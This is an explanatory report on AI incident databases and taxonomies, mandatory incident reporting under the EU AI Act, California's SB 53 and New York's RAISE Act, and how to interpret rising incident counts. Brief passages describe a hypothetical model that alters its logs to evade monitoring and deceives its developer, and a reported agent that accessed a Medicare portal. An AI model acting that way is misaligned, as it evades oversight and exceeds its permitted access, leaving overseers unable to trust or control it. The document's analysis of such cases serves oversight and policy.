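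The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy sorts incidents by technical cause. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, used this arrest as their worked example:

1. The annotator takes the system's goal from the reports. Here it is plainly translation.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, such as one about gender bias in Google Translate, to see how those systems worked and failed.
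3. The annotator infers the methods. A news story mentioned that Facebook had moved to neural networks for translation, so the labels are "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", which roughly means learning from patterns in how words occur together.
4. The annotator infers the technical causes. The same coverage noted that Arabic has many dialects, which makes it hard to translate automatically. The labels are "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

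Annotators attach each label to a passage in the reports, explain their reasoning, and mark the label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is probable. This is more honest than confidently naming a single cause. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor covered, 51% of the labels were "potential". The uncertainty is mostly about how the systems worked and why they failed. In a July 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a convolutional neural network, a design common in image recognition, is a known technology in 47 incidents and a potential one in another 39. By contrast, each potential goal listed there appears in only one incident.

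Letting old labels guide new ones is risky. If an annotator guesses that a translation failure came from limited data, the next annotator finds that guess while looking for precedents and may repeat it. After ten incidents, limited data could look like a well-established cause when all ten labels rest on one guess. A careful reader can use the "potential" mark and the written reasoning to trace the labels back to that guess, but a chart of common causes would omit this information.

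The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built its taxonomy around harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, annotators look for an entity that experienced a harm event or harm issue and for a direct link to an AI system. For the "good morning" arrest, they would start with the man rather than the translation software, and record that he lost his liberty, where this happened, and what kind of organisation was using the system. They would also have to decide whether the harm was tangible (an observable injury, loss or damage) or intangible (such as a violation of rights). Two annotators could reasonably disagree, because a wrongful arrest has elements of both.

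An engineer studying how translation systems fail would find Incident 72 more easily through GMF, while a civil rights lawyer would find it more easily through CSET. GMF covers technical failures, so none of the causes it lists in the worked example refers to the police, even though an officer who could read Arabic would probably have prevented the arrest. Anyone who relied on those labels alone might conclude that the solution was more training data.

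### Why no taxonomy covers the whole database

When Paeth and colleagues wrote their review, 214 of the 750-odd incidents had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF classifications. GMF doesn't fit every incident because some involve no technical failure to label. A system that produces a convincing deepfake of a politician, for example, is working as intended. CSET's categories apply more widely, but Paeth and colleagues describe its taxonomy as an illustration of what annotation can do rather than an attempt to classify everything.

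Labour matters too, though perhaps less than one might expect. Pittaras and McGregor's annotators needed 20 to 30 minutes for an incident when they had to invent new labels, and 3 to 5 minutes when the labels already existed. Annotating 1,800 incidents would therefore take 600 to 900 hours at the slower rate and 90 to 150 at the faster one. A funded team could manage either, but Pittaras and McGregor used doctoral-level machine-learning researchers and engineers, whose time is expensive. CSET's procedure multiplies the work. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, two people classify every incident independently, a colleague reviews the result, and the team rechecks a random selection before publication.

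Some reports lack the facts needed to classify an incident, and more annotation time would not supply them. CSET's first taxonomy covered 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and annotators answered "unclear/unknown" for 44 of them when asked whether the event had caused harm or narrowly missed it. The database also keeps growing, so a taxonomy that covered every incident in June would have gaps by July. According to the AIID's *List of taxonomies*, the groups that contribute taxonomies are responsible for them, so nobody at the AIID is obliged to fill those gaps.

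### Reclassifying incidents with language models

Language models could remove most of the labour of classifying incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses one to process reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID). The model sorts each incident by risk domain, subdomain and cause, rates its severity for ten types of harm, and assigns it a risk level under the EU's AI Act. Arcola AI built and runs the software. Of the taxonomies on the AIID's own site, MIT's covers the most incidents. In an August 2026 copy of the database, its labels for intent add up to 988 incidents, when the numbering had already passed 1,600. MIT says the charts on its own site cover the full dataset.

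Coverage is useful only if the labels are right. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the reports and the instructions the software receives. They then resolved their disagreements to agree on a label for each rating, and the team compared the labels from eight language models with theirs.

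For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa. They divided the squared distance between two raters' scores by the squared distance expected by chance, then subtracted the result from one. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a large disagreement lowers the score much more than a small one. The two reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity, which researchers usually call "fair", and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, which they call "moderate".

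With the original instructions, several models matched or beat these human scores on severity, domain and cause. They did much worse on the AI Act, where four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With all five suggestions added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human scores on every taxonomy. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time in repeated runs, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model.

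MIT concludes that the software is about as accurate as human reviewers, but the evidence is weak. With only ten incidents, one changed label moves a simple agreement score by ten percentage points. The team also used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions and to measure the results, so the final scores are probably too high. MIT plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing, before it reclassifies the whole AIID.

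The comparison also favours the models, because it measures them against the reviewers' consensus but measures the reviewers against each other. Suppose the two reviewers classified ten incidents and chose the same domain for seven. Their consensus would match both of them on those seven and usually one of them on each of the other three, so each reviewer would match it on about 8.5 incidents on average. A model that matched the consensus on seven would equal the published human baseline but be less accurate than a typical reviewer. Comparing the model with a third person who had no part in the consensus would be fairer. Where the human baseline is low, as it is for severity, reaching it is weak evidence that a rating is right. MIT advises users to treat patterns in the tracker as indicative and to check them by further analysis.

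### AIM and AIAAIC

The tracker still depends on people to choose the incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automates that choice as well. The OECD has used the following method since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening. AIM takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
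2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately from its full text. The most common label among the articles becomes the label of the event.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as severity and country. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' ranking in their own countries.
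5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with the new event.

AIM could misrecord the Toyooka crash in ways that an AIID editor would probably catch. If three newspapers covered the crash and two stressed that nobody was hurt, the models might label those two articles as hazards, and AIM would classify the event as a hazard by two votes to one. The votes may not be independent, since newspapers often print the same agency story. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the software will probably treat later coverage as a separate event, so it could record coverage of the investigators' findings as a second crash.

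AIID and AIM also handle doubtful claims differently. An AIID editor would write "reportedly" if an event's only source was anonymous. AIM classified a story about a company that had supposedly replaced most of its programmers with AI as an incident, even though the explanation on the OECD's site describes the information as "unverified and anonymous". The OECD's account of its method gives no accuracy figure and doesn't mention a person checking entries. The same page gives the daily output as around 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

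The AIAAIC repository is closer to the AIID, because people select its cases from public reports and write them up by hand. It also lacks whatever the press and the courts leave out. The table compares the four.

| Collection | Sources | Size | Checks | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submitted public reports, including news, court filings and official notices | Numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | Editors compare each entry with its sources | None given in the editors' guide |
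| AIM | News articles from Event Registry | More than 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | A second language model and a vote among articles | None given in the OECD's method |
| AIAAIC | Public reports | More than 850 cases in 2022 | Manual selection and writing | None known |
| MIT tracker | Reports already in the AIID | 988 incidents with MIT labels on the AIID's site in August 2026 | Spot-checks by people | Comparable to agreement between two reviewers, in a pilot of ten incidents |

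AIM's total on the OECD's search page is more than nine times the AIID's highest number. AIM searches far more news and counts hazards, many of which the AIID would file as issues or leave out. An unknown part of the difference must also come from stories that lasted longer than four days, which AIM may have counted twice.

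## What must companies report, and what can stay private?

Companies often know about events that never reach a public database, because they hold the logs and receive the complaints. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report some of these events to an authority. These laws cover fewer events than one might expect, and most reports will probably stay private.

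### Who reports, to whom and by when

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to report any "serious incident" involving a "high-risk" system. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems for sorting job applicants, scoring credit and ranking emergency calls. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the big chatbots. The American laws apply only to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the largest models.

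| Law | Who reports | To whom | Latest deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force and enforceable |
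| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights, ten days to report a death, and 15 days for everything else. The count starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Within these limits, it must report immediately once it has established that its system probably played a part or, for a death, once it suspects that the system did. It may send an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before changing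 the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy. Article 73 is in a different chapter and kept its start date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is hard to see whom Article 73 could bind before December 2027.

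The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that a company launches in November 2027 and never changes much might therefore never fall under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The reporting duty for providers of general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. Commitment 9 of the code gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

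### What counts as reportable

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), an illness counts as serious harm to health if it puts someone in hospital, and a psychological illness counts if it keeps someone from significant everyday activities. A power cut that engineers fully repair within two days would probably not count as a disruption of infrastructure, because it is reversible.

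California uses a different term, the "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues quote the four events that SB 53 includes:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
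- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. New York's law uses the same definition, though an earlier version of that law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Deception is the only item on the list that a developer must report before anyone is harmed, and developers do not have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

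### An ambulance that comes too late

A hypothetical case shows how narrow these triggers are. Suppose the postponed EU rules already apply, and a software company sells a European ambulance service a system that ranks emergency calls. The system is built on a general-purpose model from a developer in California. A man calls with chest pains, the system ranks his call as low priority, and the dispatcher follows the ranking. The man dies before the ambulance arrives.

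This is a serious incident under Article 73. According to the European Commission's draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have happened in the same form without it. Indirect causes count, so the incident qualifies even though a human dispatcher made the final decision. The ambulance service must inform the software company, within 24 hours according to the draft, and the company has ten days to report. If the company doesn't answer within 24 hours, the ambulance service must report the death itself. The developer of the underlying model may also have to report the incident under Article 55 if it finds out.

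In California the same death is not reportable, because one death is not a catastrophe under the law and a bad ranking is a mistake rather than a loss of control. In Europe, the AI Act's reporting duty depends on the product. If the software were legally a medical device, the Act would require a report only for an infringement of fundamental rights, and the death would fall under the rules on medical devices. Cars and aircraft also have their own rules, so Article 73 would not cover a crash like the one in Toyooka.

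Now suppose the dispatcher hears how ill the man sounds, ignores the ranking and sends an ambulance in time. The system made the same mistake, but none of the three laws requires a report.

The third event is a harm spread thinly over many people. The system takes 15 seconds longer to rank a call than the old procedure did, and the service handles 400,000 calls a year. A few callers probably die because of the delay, but nobody can say which ones. For any particular death, the delay probably made no difference, so no single case passes the test of causation. The delay could therefore cause more deaths than the wrong ranking without ever triggering a report.

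If only callers with foreign accents were delayed, the company might have to report it, because the delay could infringe their right to equal treatment. The draft guidance limits such reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", and gives the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The number of people affected would then count in favour of reporting, though the company could argue that a 15-second delay does not interfere significantly with their rights.

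SB 53's deception clause covers a different kind of near miss. Suppose the Californian developer uses its model internally to write code, and an engineer discovers that the model has been altering its logs so that the monitoring software won't flag it. Nobody has been harmed. The developer would have to report this to California within 15 days, but only if the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has increased, and has an obvious interest in deciding that it hasn't.

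| Event | Article 73, once it fully applies | Article 55 and the Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man dies | Yes | Yes, if the developer learns of its model's role | No |
| The dispatcher catches the error | No | No | No |
| Every call takes 15 seconds longer | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Only callers with foreign accents wait longer | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| The model deceives its developer | No | Not unless it also causes a serious security breach | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

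### Three months before the government heard

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September. None of the three laws would probably have required a report on these facts alone, which include no death, injury or catastrophe. A deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened the delay between August and 10 September, but not the time OpenAI took to discover the access.

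All the deadlines above depend on what the company knows. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit only if it had made the discovery on or after 26 August. A 72-hour limit would have required notice by 3 September at the latest. Neither limit would have shortened the gap between June and August, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The European Commission's form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), at least makes such gaps visible, because it has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date when the manufacturer realised that it had to report.

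A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives it a reason not to look too hard for incidents. The AI Act counters this by requiring providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the Act does not specify how providers should analyse the data. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

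### Which reports the public will see

A report under Article 73 goes to a national authority, which must notify the European Commission. A report about a general-purpose model goes to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate to combine or publish these reports, and no public disclosure requirement in the American laws. California exempts its reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a reader might learn how many critical safety incidents were reported without learning which developers reported them or what happened.

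Some cases will become public in other ways. When the AI Office finds that a company under its direct supervision has broken the rules, the Omnibus requires the Office to publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty. But a serious incident doesn't always involve a violation, and an authority may decide that no action is necessary. Companies can also publish their own accounts, and families can sue.

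California would not require anyone to report the death of the man who waited for an ambulance, but the death would still have a fair chance of appearing in the AI Incident Database, since his family might go to court or to a newspaper. California's officials would know about the model that altered its logs, but the incident would probably not appear in any public database unless the developer disclosed it or an employee leaked it.

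### Why pilots and security researchers report

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and the plane hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

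The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding a confidential reporting system that has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to penalise anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots also have a selfish reason to report, because a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else.

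Software security relies on different incentives. MITRE, the organisation behind ATLAS, has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system since 1999. It gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number, so that people can tell whether they are discussing the same one. A researcher who finds a flaw typically tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days. The researcher or the maker then publishes the flaw under its CVE number, even if no attacker has used it. The researcher gets credit and sometimes money, the maker gets a chance to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, and customers can check whether they have installed the fix. If the maker refuses to cooperate, the researcher can usually get a number through another organisation.

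AI has a few of these conditions. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety policies of 11 developers and found that eight explicitly offered bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, and six had a channel for reporting problems. The companies may do more in private. But these reports go to the company, and nothing obliges it to share what it learns with competitors. Aviation was in roughly the same position when United warned only its own pilots.

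AI also has no neutral body like NASA to receive reports. A European company would report to the same authority that can order corrective measures and must take appropriate action within seven days. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for raising concerns about catastrophic risk, but this is not a promise to forgive an honest mistake that someone reports.

Even with such a promise, many near misses would remain unknown. A pilot who has almost hit a mountain generally knows it, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The CVE system would also be difficult to copy. An ordinary software flaw usually belongs to particular versions of a program, and an update can fix it. An AI model may fail only once in a thousand attempts, and the company may replace the model before anyone can repeat the failure. There is also no agreed way to decide when two failures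 of a model are the same flaw.

### How much should be compulsory?

According to Sidhu and colleagues, a 2025 proposal by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, researchers at Georgetown's CSET, would make reporting mandatory for all incidents, regardless of severity, and for near misses. The main argument is that companies tend to leave out whatever embarrasses them when reporting is voluntary, so the data are patchy and misleading. Broad reporting could also reveal harms like the 15-second delay, which look trivial in each case but serious in total.

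*AI Incident Collection*, an earlier explainer by Frase and Dixon, compares two kinds of report that American banks file to help catch criminals. Banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. The rule is clear and the reports are easy to analyse, but criminals learned to move money without triggering it. Banks must therefore also report suspicious activity, using free text and categories that the Treasury updates. These reports are messier but much better at revealing new crimes. By this analogy, the EU's list of serious harms resembles the $10,000 rule. It will produce tidy reports about the kinds of harm lawmakers thought of, but it will miss the log-altering model.

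One objection to broad reporting criteria is that they can produce many reports that lead to no action. The burden would fall most heavily on small companies, and authorities would also have to read the reports. If the emergency-call system made one small ranking error in every 1,000 calls, a rule that covered all errors would yield 400 reports a year from a single ambulance service. Frase and Dixon accept that different incidents need different rules. They would want every AI incident involving law enforcement to be reported, but not a robot vacuum cleaner getting stuck on the stairs.

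Privacy is harder to deal with because investigators may need the whole conversation to find out why a chatbot harmed someone. That conversation can contain the person's medical history or details about relatives who never agreed to share them. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even after their names are removed. Frase and Dixon suggest giving the public summaries and trends, while regulators and auditors see the detailed analysis. This would limit exposure but make it harder for outsiders to check whether the regulator had understood a case.

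Companies also fear that their reports will be used against them in court. A frank account of why a system failed could help a grieving family win a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers will prefer a vague one. Lawmakers could bar the use of reports in lawsuits, but the family might then lose its best evidence. Aviation avoids much of this conflict by excluding accidents from its protection and concentrating on events in which nobody was hurt. The same division seems sensible for AI, with compulsory reports for serious harm and protected voluntary reports for near misses. In the explainer, Frase and Dixon also expect AI to need a mixture of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

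### The OECD's common form

Companies' reports are easier to compare if they contain the same kinds of information. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, based on its definition of an AI incident. Governments can choose whether to use it, but according to the European Commission's draft, the EU seeks to align with the OECD wherever possible.

In the emergency call example, the choice of form affects what gets reported. The EU's form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, concentrates on identifying the product, for instance by its serial number and software version. The company must also report what went wrong and the likely cause, but can leave the definitive cause to a later report. The software company could answer that the system had ranked a call too low. The OECD's framework covers whether the system was the direct cause or a contributing factor,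 how autonomous it was, and whether people relied on it too much or made errors of their own. A report that addressed those points would include the dispatcher's role.

The forms also differ in whose harm they cover. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's form focuses on users, while the OECD's covers a wider range of people and organisations, including children, businesses and trade unions. In the ambulance case, the user was the dispatcher, not the man who died.

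With a longer form, companies may have to guess at some answers. The company may not know within ten days, for example, whether the dispatcher relied too heavily on the ranking. Sidhu and colleagues would let companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and send the detailed analysis later.

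## What can a rising number of incidents show?

Most of the reports that companies must file will stay private, so anyone asking whether AI is doing more harm has to start with the public collections. According to Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 already exceeded the total for 2024. The increase could mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists and editors now catch more of what goes wrong.

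### How fast the AI Incident Database is growing

The AI Incident Database (AIID) numbers incidents in the order editors add them, and Atherton, one of its editors, publishes regular roundups of the new numbers. The last row of the table is calculated from the highest incident number on the database's home page on 16 November 2026.

| Period | Incident numbers | Incidents added | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
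| June–July 2025 | Up to 1152 | More than 60 | More than 30 |
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | About 60 |

The monthly column makes the roundups on the AI Incident Database's blog comparable, since they have variously covered one, two or three months. Atherton counted "over sixty" new incidents in the roundup for June and July 2025, and the next roundup covered three months. The total rose by about two thirds between the two, but the monthly pace hardly changed. The pace did roughly double between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

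An incident's number shows when an editor entered it, not when the event happened. For example, Incident 1336 concerns deepfake videos from the Delhi election of February 2020, but Atherton listed it among the additions for the winter of 2025–26. Between February and April 2026, Atherton also searched news sources in the Balkans for incidents missing from the database, which led to the addition of several scams from 2023 and 2024.

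The jump to 148 incidents has a similar explanation, at least in part. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. Judging by their titles, at least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what editors researched and do not measure how often harms occurred. Several late-July incidents involving AI agents missed the cutoff and count towards the following period.

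Sorting incidents by the date of the event would solve this problem, but the most recent months would always seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. Editors are still finding events from 2023, and they will presumably keep finding events from 2026 for years.

### Exposure, harm rate and the chance of a record

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × chance of being recorded

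For the hospital chatbot that gives wrong doses, exposure is the number of doses and the harm rate is the number of injuries per dose. If the count of recorded incidents doubles, any of the three factors may have changed, and one of them may have fallen. The table shows three ways the chatbot's recorded incidents could rise from 10 in its first year to 20 in its second.

| | Doses | Injuries per 100,000 doses | Injuries | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
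|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Second year, if doctors use the chatbot more | 400,000 | 20 | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Second year, if newspapers pay more attention | 100,000 | 25 | 25 | 80% | 20 |
| Second year, if the chatbot gets worse | 100,000 | 80 | 80 | 25% | 20 |

In the case where doctors use the chatbot more, each dose is half as risky as before, but twice as many patients are harmed. In the case where newspapers pay more attention, the rate and the number of injuries both fall while the count doubles. The chatbot has become more dangerous only in the last row. A hospital manager who saw only the count could not tell which case had happened, and each calls for a different response.

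Aviation researchers can separate these quantities because they know how far people fly. According to the AI Incident Database, deaths in aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970 relative to passenger miles. In AI, self-driving cars have the closest equivalent data. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, so the chance that such a crash is recorded stays fairly stable. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 of these crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage rather than injuries. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5, even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

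The 2025 mileage is the weak part of this estimate. The team scaled it up from the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's market share (49% and 68%). But using either estimate alone would give a rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, still lower than in 2024.

The OECD uses a different denominator, the total amount of AI news. It notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of that news. Using this share partly corrects for growing interest in AI, but it doesn't measure exposure. For example, more stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if chatbots were no safer.

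### What news reports over-represent and miss

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If 70% of cases got through each step, about 12% would enter the database. At 80%, about 26% would. A modest improvement at every step could therefore more than double the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

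Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral has a good chance of being recorded, as does a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. Discrimination by an algorithm has a moderate chance if someone sues. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No resident can afford to sue and no journalist covers it, so the company may replace the model before anyone describes the pattern.

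The AIID also depends on a small number of people. At the time of the study, 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of its submissions, and most of them submitted articles they happened to read. If a few of them changed jobs or learned another language, the database could show a trend even if the incidents themselves had not changed.

Even when an incident is reported, the report may not identify the system responsible. Booth found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. When a deepfake scam runs as an advertisement on Facebook, for example, journalists can name Meta but usually not the company whose software made the video. Ranking companies by number of incidents would therefore penalise those whose involvement is easy to see.

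Common harms can also fade from the news. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, according to MIT's incident tracker. There may have been less misinformation, or editors may have stopped treating fake videos as news. A harm can also become too common for each case to get its own entry. By one estimate that Booth cites, the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026. The AIID recorded the episode as a single entry, Incident 1329, which counts the same in the total as an entry for a robot that crashed into a bus shelter.

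A count is still useful as a minimum. If a database contains six well-documented cases of a harm, there were at least six, and a reader can learn from them how the harm came about. But some database entries are unproven allegations or duplicates, and counting them can make the minimum too high.

### How Mengesha and colleagues estimate a trend

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing two periods that does not rely on the count alone. The analyst begins by writing a "monitoring question" with four parts:

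- the subject: who or what is at risk
- the opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- the risk event: the harm to count
- the timeframe: the period over which to count it

For self-driving cars, the question is how many crashes causing injury or damage (risk event) these cars (subject) have per million miles on American public roads (opportunity) in a calendar year (timeframe). A question can be too narrow. If an analyst asks only about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help, a database may return many near matches, such as cases involving adults or people who survived, but few exact ones. Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a sign that the question may need to be broader.

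The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in both periods. The method sorts evidence into four tiers:

1. Direct measurement, such as crash reports that companies must file.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and web traffic.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates. Crash reports are in tier 1, but the mileage of self-driving cars is in tier 2, so the team had only medium confidence that the crash rate was falling.

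The directions of the harm rate and the exposure then give one of four trajectories.

| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rises | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falls | Mitigating | Receding |

An escalating harm calls for urgent attention. With a concentrating harm, fewer people are exposed but they fare worse, so protecting that group makes more sense. If the analyst cannot establish either direction, they label the harm "unclassifiable".

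Comparing incident counts from two periods can be more reliable than estimating the total number of incidents. If a source misses nine in ten incidents in both years, its counts are far too low, but the ratio between them is right. This works only if the bias stays the same, and growing press interest in AI changes it. The four labels also don't indicate how large a harm is. A harm labelled "mitigating" may still injure more people every year, because exposure can grow faster than the injury rate falls.

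### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

The paper's main worked example concerns chatbot conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team compared how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 had the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The team first looked at the databases, which were a poor guide. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77. After the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, matches rose from two to 12, but only six of the 12 were individual cases. Of the other six, three described safety tests and three combined many events, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users. Because of these combined entries, the team's software estimated that the 12 matches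 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. The software also requires at least three matches in each period to support a trend, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

No source counts the relevant conversations directly either, so the team built an estimate from partial sources:

1. They collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between.
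2. They assumed that about 18% of these users were American and scaled the result up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this figure to every week and every chatbot, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
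4. OpenAI had also rated how well its models responded in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these ratings the team estimated that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million conversations with an undesired response in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure therefore tripled, while the harm rose by about two thirds. The rate fell from 60% (2.4 million out of 4 million) to 33% (4 million out of 12 million), and the team classified the harm as mitigating. The paper gives the change in the rate as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but the fraction is inverted. As printed, it equals about 1.8, which would mean a rising rate. The correct calculation is 1.7/3, or about 0.56 with less rounding, so the conclusion is still right.

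### How much of the result comes from OpenAI

For 850 million users, the 0.15% figure would mean nearly 1.3 million people a week. The percentage also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as Atherton notes in his summary of Incident 1253. The company warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers for such rare events.

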